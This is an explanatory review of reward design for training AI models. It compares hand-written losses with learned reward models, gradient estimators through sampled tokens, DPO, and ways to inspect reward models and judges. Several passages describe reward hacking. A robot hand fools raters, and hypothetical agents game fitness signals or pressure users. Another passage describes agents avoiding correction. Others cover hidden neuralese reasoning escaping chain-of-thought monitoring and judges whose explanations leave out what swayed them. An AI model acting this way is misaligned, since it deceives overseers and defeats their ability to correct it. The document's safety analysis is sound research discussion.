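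The study is good evidence that the best formula depends on the task, but it gives only partial support to either hand-designed losses or learned rewards. A handwritten pixel formula was among the best at removing noise. On the other three tasks, the best measures were ones that Ding and colleagues classify as learning-based, although a designer chose their structure and they still needed the original image. The study didn't include a reward model that judges a restoration without the original, so it can't show whether one would have done better. It also used simple networks and only 20 photographs.

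### Whether researchers should design reward functions

The theoretical dispute is mostly about agents that act in the world. Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind presents the case against hand-written rewards in *The Reward Problem* (2024). Games come with a score or run in software where a programmer can add one, but the real world does neither. Reinforcement learning can't spread to many real tasks if an expert has to write a reward function for each one. Mathewson also draws on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that learn win in the long run over methods built around people's ideas of how to think. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a related reason to learn the reward, which is that users often understand their goal only implicitly.

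Mathewson acknowledges that hand-written rewards have produced some of the field's best results. In Go, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss was enough. For the video game Dota, experts chose a weighted mix of signals, and an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly. In the racing game Gran Turismo, a reward for progress around the track taught the agent to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking. This last example can support either side, because the designers found a formula that worked, but only after watching the agent and recognising that something was missing.

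Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for the opposite priority in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). In future agents that learn mainly from reward, he says, the reward function will be a tiny part of the code with an enormous effect. For instance, reversing the reward in a program that learns board games would make it superhuman at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximize it.

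His main example of the difficulty is a penalty for lying. The penalty applies only when something detects the lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. Replacing the formula with human raters doesn't solve this. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters correctly recognised what looked like a good grasp. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

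Supporters of learned rewards can reply that people are able to keep correcting the reward as the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues found that such updates mattered. In the game Pong, a reward model trained only on early comparisons sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a broader version. In their example, a user who wants to get fitter has an agent whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps, and a neural network adjusts the mix according to the user's satisfaction.

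Byrnes answers them in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and it could raise reported satisfaction by pressuring the user. If every possible mixture of signals rewards some behavior like this, no method for choosing among the mixtures will help. Byrnes accepts that correction works well today because developers can switch an agent off and change its reward. He expects this to fail once agents can plan well enough to anticipate and avoid correction.

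Byrnes says that no one, himself included, has a formula that works, but he thinks one might exist because of how the human brain works. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarizes his view of the brain as a large learning system, by his rough estimate 96 percent of the brain, and a smaller steering system that sends it rewards. Since people sometimes care about one another for its own sake, he infers that some innate reward leads to compassion, and he wants researchers to find out how. He suspects that this reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, not just on what they do. Such a reward could in principle distinguish lying from getting caught.

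The two sides disagree less about formulas than they first seem to. Mathewson accepts that a hand-written reward may be better if people can easily express their judgment in code. Byrnes accepts that a reward function can contain a learning algorithm, but argues that the designer still has to choose its training data and loss, and that a bad choice only moves the loophole. The double backflip is a small, harmless example of how much these choices matter.

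They differ more sharply on whether learning can supply a goal that nobody knows how to specify. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that a learned reward is limited by its training data. A learned reward can still be easier to learn from than the true reward behind it. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 1,400 simulated comparisons, and these did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. But the goal in that experiment was already known, and the learned reward only made it easier to reach. If the comparisons never distinguish honesty from undetected lying, a model fitted to them won't either.

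The three experiments can't settle what will happen with powerful agents. Their raters saw an entire image, or a short summary with the post it came from, and nothing the model did out of sight affected the result. Raters can still miss faults, such as a false statement, but hidden faults matter much more when an agent acts for weeks with little supervision. Byrnes's argument also depends on how future agents will work. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that alignment failures will return because reward functions are written in code, not in natural language. Rewards based on criteria written in natural language already loosen this constraint, but the designer then relies on a language model to interpret the criteria.

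### Testing a simple rule

A designer might write the loss by hand when a reference output exists and the error is confined to particular pixels or words, and learn the reward when many different outputs are equally good. The cases so far only partly fit this rule.

| Task | Is there a reference? | Are many different outputs good? | What worked well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Yes | Relatively few | A pixel formula |
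| Removing blur, super-resolution, compression | Yes | Many | Measures with learned features |
| Summarization | Yes | Many | A learned reward |
| Backflip | No | Many | A learned reward, in its developers' opinion |
| Go | No | Many | A hand-written reward for winning |

Removing noise fits the rule well. But for deblurring, super-resolution and compression, the rule's two halves conflict, because an original exists but many other sharp images would also be convincing. Summaries have the same problem. Whether a reference exists therefore matters less than how much choice the input leaves, and distance from the reference is a reasonable measure of error only when it leaves little.

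Go is an exception to the second half of the rule. Countless different games end in a win, but a designer can ignore their differences because the rules decide who won. The same is true of mathematics problems with known answers and programs with reliable tests. Having many good outputs is therefore a reason to learn the reward only if nobody can write a test that separates good outputs from bad ones.

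A better rule would be to write the objective by hand when the input nearly determines the answer or a program can check for success, and to learn it when acceptable outputs vary widely and only people can tell which are good. For restoration tasks, which fall in between, a mixture seems best, since comparing the output with the original keeps it faithful while learned features allow some freedom in texture.

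Text can also contain local errors that people can identify without a reference. A LessWrong discussion, *on learning to summarize*, gives the example of a model that writes "Paris, the capital of Canada". An annotator can mark the wrong word, and a hand-written loss can make that word less likely in that context without a reward model. Someone still has to find each mistake, so the loss automates only the correction. This method doesn't work when a summary leaves out the main point of a story, because there is no wrong word to mark.

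## Whether gradients from a judge can train a text generator

Most reward models for text are neural networks, so they can be differentiated, as image scorers can. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) uses the derivatives to revise a text generator's answer while it is responding to a user, without changing its weights. Using them to train the generator is harder because the gradient has to pass back through the choice of every word.

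### Why sampling a word stops the gradient

Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of three words is completing the sentence "The film was". It gives "great" a probability of 0.1, "fine" 0.5 and "dull" 0.4, and a judge scores the three possible sentences 1, 0.6 and 0. The average score is 0.4. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a gradient, which we can calculate exactly here by summing over the three outcomes. A 64-token answer from a vocabulary of 150,000 has about 10³³¹ possible versions, too many to sum over, so real training has to estimate the gradient from samples.

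A network computes raw scores called logits and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total of the exponentials. In this example, the natural logarithms of the probabilities can serve as the logits. One way to draw a word is to add random noise to each logit and pick the word with the largest sum. This picks each word with its softmax probability if the noise is Gumbel noise, computed for each word as −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

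| Word | Logit | Noise in one draw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | −2.30 | 2.1 | −0.20 |
| fine | −0.69 | 0.1 | −0.59 |
| dull | −0.92 | −0.4 | −1.32 |

"Great" wins this draw. Raising the logit of "fine" by 0.01 would change neither the winner nor the score, so the derivative is zero. Raising it by 0.4 would make "fine" win, and the score would drop abruptly from 1 to 0.6. As with the step reward, every sampled derivative is zero even though the average has a slope. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that turning continuous noise into a discrete choice typically causes this problem, whatever the noise.

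### Blending the words

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the choice of a winner with a weighted mixture:

weight of word i = e^(total_i / τ) / Σⱼ e^(total_j / τ).

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight spreads. For the draw above, it has this effect:

| Temperature | great | fine | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
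| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. With Gumbel-softmax, the next step receives a weighted average of the embeddings instead of a single token's embedding. Every operation then has a derivative, so the judge's gradient can reach the logits.

The gradient is biased, however, because training raises the average score of blends, while users will get real words. Lowering the temperature τ brings the blends closer to real words but makes the gradient erratic. The derivative of a word's weight w with respect to its own logit is w(1 − w)/τ. At a temperature of 0.01, this is almost zero for the draw above, but it reaches 25 when two words are nearly tied. Jang and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training.

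The judge may also give meaningless scores to blends. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that reward models are trained only on real tokens, so their gradients are reliable only when a blend is close to a real token. When the generator gives several words similar probabilities, the blend is far from all of them.

### Drawing a real word and pretending it was a blend

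The straight-through estimator gives the judge the real word, so the judge never has to score a blend of words. The estimator treats the output as if it were the model's list of probabilities only in the backward pass. Training still uses the judge's derivatives, which describe how the score would change if the word became slightly more like another word.

Gourevitch and colleagues point out that two judges can agree on every real word and still have different derivatives. In the three-word example, let g and f be the weights on "great" and "fine". One judge computes g + 0.6f and the other g² + 0.6f². A real word has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so both judges give scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and no test on real sentences could tell them apart. The straight-through estimator nevertheless gives different average gradients:

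| Word | Correct gradient | Straight-through, first judge | Straight-through, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.012 |
| fine | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| dull | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.128 |

The estimate is exact for the first judge, as it is for any linear score. With the second judge, training makes the best word less likely. That judge's derivative for "great" is zero whenever the model draws another word, which happens nine times in ten. A policy gradient would be correct on average for both judges, since it uses only the scores.

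Straight-through Gumbel-softmax combines the two ideas by drawing a real word with Gumbel noise and using the blend's derivative in the backward pass. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff, in which a lower temperature reduces bias but increases variance. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) finds that some bias generally remains even as the temperature approaches zero, because the forward and backward passes use different embeddings.

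Both estimators did well in the original tests. In one, a network with two layers of 20 random choices, each among ten options, predicted the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The prediction loss was 59.0 with blends, 59.7 with the straight-through version and 73.1 with the score-function estimator behind policy gradients. Language involves far more options per choice. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) used the straight-through version for the hidden reasoning steps of a chess-playing language model. When tokens were drawn from the whole vocabulary of about 150,000 at a temperature of 8, the noise outweighed the model's probabilities and the output was incoherent. The main experiment drew each token from only the 20 most likely, at a temperature of 4.

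### GRADE and the film reviews

In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) tested whether these estimators could replace policy gradients in training Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The model read the opening of a film review, continued it for up to 64 tokens, and was rewarded for sounding positive. The judge was another copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier on top, which Nel had trained on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative. Nel trained the model for 250 updates with each method and ran the final test on 25,000 other reviews.

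| Method | Average test reward | Reported gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |

The straight-through version's reward was 50 percent higher than PPO's and 24 percent higher than REINFORCE's. This is good evidence that a judge's gradient can pass through dozens of sampled tokens and raise the judge's score on new prompts. The evidence that the method produces better reviews is weak, because the same classifier supplied the reward and the test scores, and no people rated the outputs. The classifier might have given a very high score to a continuation that repeated "wonderful" 30 times.

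This is more of a concern because the straight-through model moved much further from its starting point. Its KL divergence from the original model rose to about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. Nel takes the larger divergence as a sign that stable gradients allowed larger improvements. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who also trained models to write positive film reviews, warn in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily better if it comes with a much higher divergence. They therefore compared methods across a range of divergences.

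Nel's training objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the divergence. If the reported divergence is the one in that objective, the straight-through model's penalty was between 1.0 and 1.2, more than the highest probability a classifier can give. Its total would then be below zero, compared with about 0.6 for REINFORCE. Even the untrained model would do better, since its penalty is zero and its score can't be negative.

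The variance figures also contradict part of the paper's theory. Nel states that under mild conditions the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the policy gradient, and gives a proof sketch based on the usual advantage of derivative-based estimates. Yet the measured figure for plain Gumbel-softmax is more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE. The earlier comparisons on simple functions had already shown that neither estimator always has the lower variance. (*GRADE* calls these numbers variances in the table and standard deviations in the text, but the order is the same either way.)

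Nel suggests that the mismatch between blends and real words caused the high variance. But the plain version uses blends in both the forward and backward passes, so the mismatch arises only at test time. Long chains may be part of the explanation, because each blend feeds into the next step and the gradient can grow as it passes back through 64 steps, as it did in the 50-step image samplers. Nel did see exploding gradients. But the straight-through chain was just as long, so the blends themselves must have made things worse, perhaps because the language model had never been trained on them.

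The straight-through version's low variance is weaker evidence of a useful gradient than it seems, because the comparison does not adjust for the size of the gradients. Dividing any gradient by ten cuts its variance a hundredfold without making it more informative. A biased gradient can also have low variance while consistently pointing in the wrong direction.

The experiment provides little evidence about low temperatures. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, when the temperature had fallen only to about 1.82. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

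The method also requires the judge and the generator to share a vocabulary. The generator produces a weight for each of its tokens, and the judge must have an embedding to match each weight. If the generator treats "unwatchable" as one token and the judge splits it into three, the judge has no single embedding to put into the blend. This requirement rules out many existing reward models. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the judge receives ordinary text and can tokenize it separately.

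### DiffRO and speech tokens

The method fits speech generation more naturally. Many text-to-speech systems use a language model to turn a sentence into discrete speech tokens, which other networks then turn into sound. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) at Alibaba built a judge that reads the speech tokens directly. They replaced the audio input of an existing speech recognition model with embeddings for the speech tokens, which solved the vocabulary problem.

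In DiffRO, the judge predicts the original sentence from the speech tokens, and the reward is the log-probability it gives to the correct text. Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient of this reward pass back to the language model. Training doesn't require producing audio, and this reward needs no human ratings because the correct text is already known.

Gao and colleagues measured word error rate, the percentage of words a speech recognizer gets wrong when transcribing the audio. They started from an existing system, CosyVoice 2.0, and from a version of it fine-tuned on five speakers. On the fine-tuned version, they compared DiffRO with direct preference optimization (DPO).

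| System | Chinese | English | Difficult sentences | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2.0 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| With DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
| Fine-tuned version | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| With DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| With DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

This is stronger evidence than the film-review result because the final test used different recognizers and ran them on the finished audio. DPO may have been at a disadvantage. It needs pairs of good and bad examples, but Gao and colleagues note that a system's repeated recordings of the same sentence sound very similar, and they chose each pair from only five attempts.

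They also trained a judge to recognize emotion, among other qualities. With its reward, the share of Chinese clips that a classifier recognized as sad rose from 52 to 76 percent, and the system learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths. Each percentage comes from only about 50 clips. The classifier also appears to be the model that labeled emotions in the judge's training data, so this result is less independent of the judge than the word error rates are.

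When the judge scores an intermediate step, its gradient can change that score as intended but have little effect on the finished output. In a test of audio quality, the team trained the language model to aim for a quality score of 2 out of 5. The judge's score for the speech tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the finished audio's score, from a separate automatic measure, fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The later networks had learned from clean recordings and removed most of the noise that the language model had put into the tokens.

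### Direct preference optimization

DPO takes a different approach that never sends a gradient through a sampled word. It starts from the result that, with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

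Any model π is therefore the ideal model for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal what that reward is. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the usual loss for fitting a reward model gives

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−m)),

where m = β · [ln(π(chosen) / π_start(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_start(rejected))].

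At the start of training, π equals π_start, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, m becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is now only about 53 percent, so the loss still pushes the two answers' probabilities further apart. The push weakens as m grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

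DPO can use backpropagation because both answers are fixed texts that someone has already compared. The model only calculates their probabilities, which are smooth functions of its weights. Training needs no separate reward model and generates no new text. DPO therefore fits human choices with a differentiable loss, but it doesn't use a judge's derivative with respect to the text.

In the film-review experiment, a sentiment classifier chose the preferred continuations. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's score directly. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58 percent of the time in a test with 272 responses. They agreed on only 65 percent of these comparisons, so many of the choices were close. The largest model in these experiments had six billion parameters.

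An automatic scorer can choose the pairs of answers that methods like DPO train on, as it did in the film-review and speech experiments. This gets around Nel's objection that such methods need pairs and can't directly use an external score. A more serious limitation is that standard DPO learns only from answers already in its dataset. If training leads the model to write in a new way, the dataset has no comparisons of those new answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a reward model scores them as they appear.

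### What still blocks a judge's gradient

Some scores exist only for complete, discrete outputs. A computer can run a program that contains "<" or ">", but not one that contains 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other, and a search engine needs a real query. The straight-through estimator supplies real text in the forward pass, but compilers and search engines don't provide derivatives for the backward pass. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes that bias is especially problematic in such cases, because the score can't be meaningfully evaluated on a blend. An engineer could train a network to imitate the tool, but the quality of the gradient would then be limited by the quality of the imitation.

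Deciding when to stop causes another difficulty. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of ending its answer now, for a score of 0.4, and a 30 percent chance of adding a paragraph, for a score of 0.9. The average score is 0.55, and it rises by 0.005 for each percentage point of probability moved from stopping to continuing. Calculating this requires writing and scoring both versions, which takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of possible stopping points. A policy gradient method can instead estimate the effect by sampling one length at a time.

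Judges that answer in words can also block the gradient if they write a critique and then base their verdict on that critique. *RewardDance* avoided this by having its judge give the verdict first.

Memory can also be an obstacle. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, Zekri and Boullé (2025) studied models that generate text or DNA by gradually correcting a whole sequence. They chose policy gradients over Gumbel-softmax because Gumbel-softmax requires a differentiable reward and uses a lot of memory at scale.

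Some recent methods use a judge's gradient only to decide which tokens deserve credit, and still train the generator with a policy gradient. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses the gradients of a judge model to give each token its own reward, and trains with a version of GRPO. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a straight-through gradient to estimate how the score would change if a different token stood at each position. This estimate is a linear approximation of the judge around the actual answer, so it can be wrong in the same way as in the three-word example.

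### Hidden reasoning and known good answers

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and every sampled token in it blocks the gradient. A contributor to an AI safety forum proposed in 2026 that models reason in "neuralese" instead. The model would pass its internal vectors from one step to the next without turning them into words, so the whole chain would be differentiable.

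Training would then need only questions paired with answers that people know to be good. The model would reason silently for many steps, and backpropagation through all of them would raise the probability of the good answer. This could help with tasks such as writing jokes, where quality is hard to grade automatically. No reward model would score the output, so the model couldn't learn to exploit one.

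The proposal's author acknowledged a weakness in this approach. If a question has many good answers, the example will usually differ from the one the model was working towards. For instance, a model that had spent its reasoning on a joke about penguins would have to predict a joke about lawyers. Training would reward it for spreading its effort over all possible jokes instead of improving one. A judge that could recognize any good joke would not have this problem. Gradients through a long chain can also vanish or explode.

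Other contributors replied that a policy gradient can optimize the same objective while the model reasons in ordinary words. The model writes a chain of thought, and the reward is the log-probability it then assigns to the known good answer. This also needs no learned reward model. The author agreed but expected this method to need far more samples, which might push developers back towards reward models. If so, the proposal's main advantage is efficiency. To claim that the proposal produces safer models, one would need evidence that backpropagation leads to better behavior than a policy gradient on the same objective, and no one in the discussion offered any.

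A developer can also give up readable reasoning and still use reinforcement learning instead of backpropagating through the judge. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to the vectors that a model passes between reasoning steps. The log-probability of a step that turns the clean vector h into the noisy vector h̃ is −‖h̃ − h‖²/2σ² plus a constant, and a policy gradient can use this just as it does with a diffusion model's denoising steps. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) does something similar with Gumbel noise and blended tokens.

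*What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that OpenAI caught misaligned behavior during training by monitoring a model's chain of thought. Hashim acknowledges that models can leave important information out of their written reasoning, but argues that developers shouldn't give up readable reasoning, one of their few ways of detecting a model's intentions, before they have a replacement.

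The issue became more pressing in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes anything down. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. Fully hidden reasoning would go much further. It would remove a grader that a model might learn to fool, but developers would also lose a way to notice when a model was cheating in some other way. That is a lot to give up when a policy gradient can use the same good answers and keep the reasoning in words, and the only benefit may be that training needs fewer samples.

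## How far each kind of objective can be inspected

People can mean different things when they call one training objective more transparent than another. An objective is readable if a person can see how it turns an output into a score. It is predictable if a person can say in advance what kind of output training on it will produce. It is traceable if a person can find out what in the objective caused a bad result.

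| Objective | Readable? | Predictable? | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Yes | Partly | To a small window of the image, and to brightness, contrast or structure |
| LPIPS | The formula is, the features aren't | Mostly by testing | To a position and a layer |
| Discriminator | Only the rule for training it | By testing, and only for the current version | Only with a saved copy |
| Scalar reward model | Only the rule for training it | By testing | By changing the output and scoring it again |
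| Judge that writes reasons | Its instructions and reasons are | By testing | The reasons suggest a cause, which someone has to check |
| Written rubric | Yes | Partly, since it depends on who applies it and what it omits | To a criterion |

SSIM is the easiest to inspect. If a repaired photograph scores 0.80, an engineer can map the score window by window and see whether the network got the brightness, contrast or structure wrong.

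The LPIPS formula also fits on one line, but nobody chose which patterns its channels respond to. An engineer can find where in the image the distance is largest, but may not be able to turn that into a description such as "the fur is too smooth". A discriminator is even harder to inspect, because the signs of a fake that it has learned to detect also keep changing. People design the form of feature and adversarial losses, but what these losses respond to is largely opaque, so they are closer to reward models than to SSIM in how far they can be inspected.

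### Readable formulas with surprising results

Even a fully readable formula can have an unexpected optimum. Clark and colleagues trained an image generator to maximize a simple reward, the average squared difference between a picture and its copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Training produced stylized black-and-white images.

Some of this follows from the formula. Rotating a square picture moves each pixel through a group of four positions. If values run from 0 to 1, the differences within a group are greatest when two values are 0 and two are 1, so the reward favors extremes. But each group has six such arrangements, all with the same score. The formula also treats each color channel separately, so pure red and cyan would score as well as black and white. An enormous number of pictures therefore tie for best, and which of them appear can't be determined from the objective alone,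 because it also depends on the generator and how it is trained.

To stop a generator from making nearly identical pictures, the same team added a reward for the LPIPS distance between images in a batch. With a large weight on this term, the images became more varied but overly stylized, and their aesthetic score fell. LPIPS can work well when training minimizes the distance to an original, but we can infer little from that about what happens when training maximizes it.

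### Testing a reward model with extreme inputs

Anyone who has a scalar reward model can use it to score as many outputs as they like, though nobody can read its preferences from its weights. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used ten leading open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply. Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

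Two models from the same developer gave very different scores. The one built on Google's language model Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to words such as "freedom" and "opportunity", and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

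Asking for the worst thing ever didn't simply reverse the tokens' ranking. Many scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even though a reward model is supposed to measure quality, not frequency.

The team compared the models with people using about 1.8 million judgments from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, covering some 7,500 items. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and about 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the visitors weren't a representative sample and saw pictures, but this gap is hard to excuse.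 Christian and colleagues suspect that such groups appear disproportionately in training answers that raters rejected as unsafe. Explanations like this are difficult to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.

The source of a reward model's bias is easier to trace when researchers can repeat the training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found the same split between "love" and "freedom" in the original Gemma and Llama language models from which the reward models were built. They then trained their own reward models from both, using identical preference data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly durable. A reward model's scores therefore depend partly on which language model it was built from, not only on the human ratings.

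One-word answers are a narrow test, and it isn't clear how much these quirks affect a model trained on the scores. For longer answers, the 2025 team used the reward model's gradient to search for tokens that would raise the score. The highest-scoring answers were often ungrammatical strings of cheerful words and emojis. A language model trained with a KL penalty might never write such a string, so the error might do little harm.

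### Finding what changed a score

Researchers can also start from a pair of ordinary answers and ask why one scored higher. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason, such as "it breaks the solution into steps", and tests it by rewriting both answers. If the reason is right, adding steps to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring one should lower its score.

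Most explanations that sounded plausible failed this test. Across three reward models, explanations from GPT-4o passed in both directions 35 to 38 percent of the time. Explanations from smaller language models trained on the test results passed 38 to 48 percent of the time. Some failures may come from the rewriting, because another language model did it and could have changed more than intended.

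For one reward model, the method identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The team then trained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer had these features. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the faults. The same was true of the other two reward models.

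Developers may know about a fault and still fail to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, all of which earlier work had tried to fix. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, searched reward models for neurons whose activity tracks such features, and found most of them in the early layers. Suppressing these neurons, less than 2 percent of the total, reduced several biases without making the models worse overall. Researchers can partly trace a bias this way, but they have to name it first.

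### Judges that give reasons

A reward seems easier to inspect when the judge writes out its reasons. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained a language model to compare two answers in writing and then give a verdict. In one example, a user asks for two ocean animals. One answer names two and the other three, and the judge chooses the first because that answer does what the user asked. A scalar reward model could make the same choice but would give only a number.

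The team trained the judge by having it write many comparisons and reinforcing the ones whose verdict matched the human choice. On familiar kinds of prompt, its accuracy was 73.9 percent, about the same as an ordinary reward model's, and on unfamiliar kinds it did better than the reward model. But this training checks only the verdict, so it also reinforces bad arguments that happen to reach the right verdict.

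Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found many verdicts of this kind when they compared the reasons given by 19 language models with those of human experts. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the expert. The larger model, o3, noticed that the other answer was too long and left out the product's name, but o3-mini praised the emojis and formatting and gave none of the expert's four reasons. Even the best models, including GPT-5, matched only about 40 percent of the experts' reasons, though a limit on how many reasons they could list may have lowered this figure.

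When the team rewarded a judge for matching experts' reasons as well as their verdicts, the share of matching reasons rose from 25 to 37 percent, and its verdicts became more accurate too. This doesn't show that the reasons determined the verdicts, because a judge could learn to list the considerations experts mention while choosing on some other basis.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six judges pairs of answers with irrelevant labels, such as a date of 1950 on one answer and 2025 on the other, and then swapped the labels. The answers stay the same, so any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the labels.

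| Judge and task | Label | Change in how often it chose the first answer | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Date | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Author's education | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Date | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |

The judges' explanations did not reliably show what influenced their verdicts. One label strongly affected Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts but never appeared in its explanations, while Qwen3's explanations often included ethnicity, which had almost no effect. Gender had little influence on any judge. The judges are old models, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current ones.

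The order of the output also matters. The instructions listed the verdict before the reason, so the written reason probably came too late to affect the choice. Mahan and colleagues raised an untrained judge's accuracy on one dataset from 52 to 68 percent by asking it to reason first. Reasoning before a verdict can therefore change it, even if some of the stated reasons play no part. A judge that answers first, as in *RewardDance*, avoids a break in the gradient during reward backpropagation, but it can only give its reasons afterwards.

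Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, went further in separating evidence from verdict. Their judge writes notes on each summary, with supporting passages from the source, and can't edit them later. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone. This made both the verdicts and the explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. The notes could still be biased, but a developer can check them against the source.

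Other designs make the score more detailed. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues train a reward model that writes a critique and scores individual passages, so a developer can see which phrase lost points.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that people can read before training starts. In the version used by *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

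R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives a weight of 5 to recommending a doctor's visit, 3 to naming the main side effect and 2 to avoiding jargon. An answer that misses only the side effect scores 0.7, and anyone can trace the lost 0.3 to that item.

If a bad answer scores highly, then probably either the judge credited a criterion that the answer doesn't meet or the rubric left something out. To detect judge errors, *Rubric Dropout* grades answers twice during training, once with the judge that supplies the reward and once with a stronger model from a different family. It then counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

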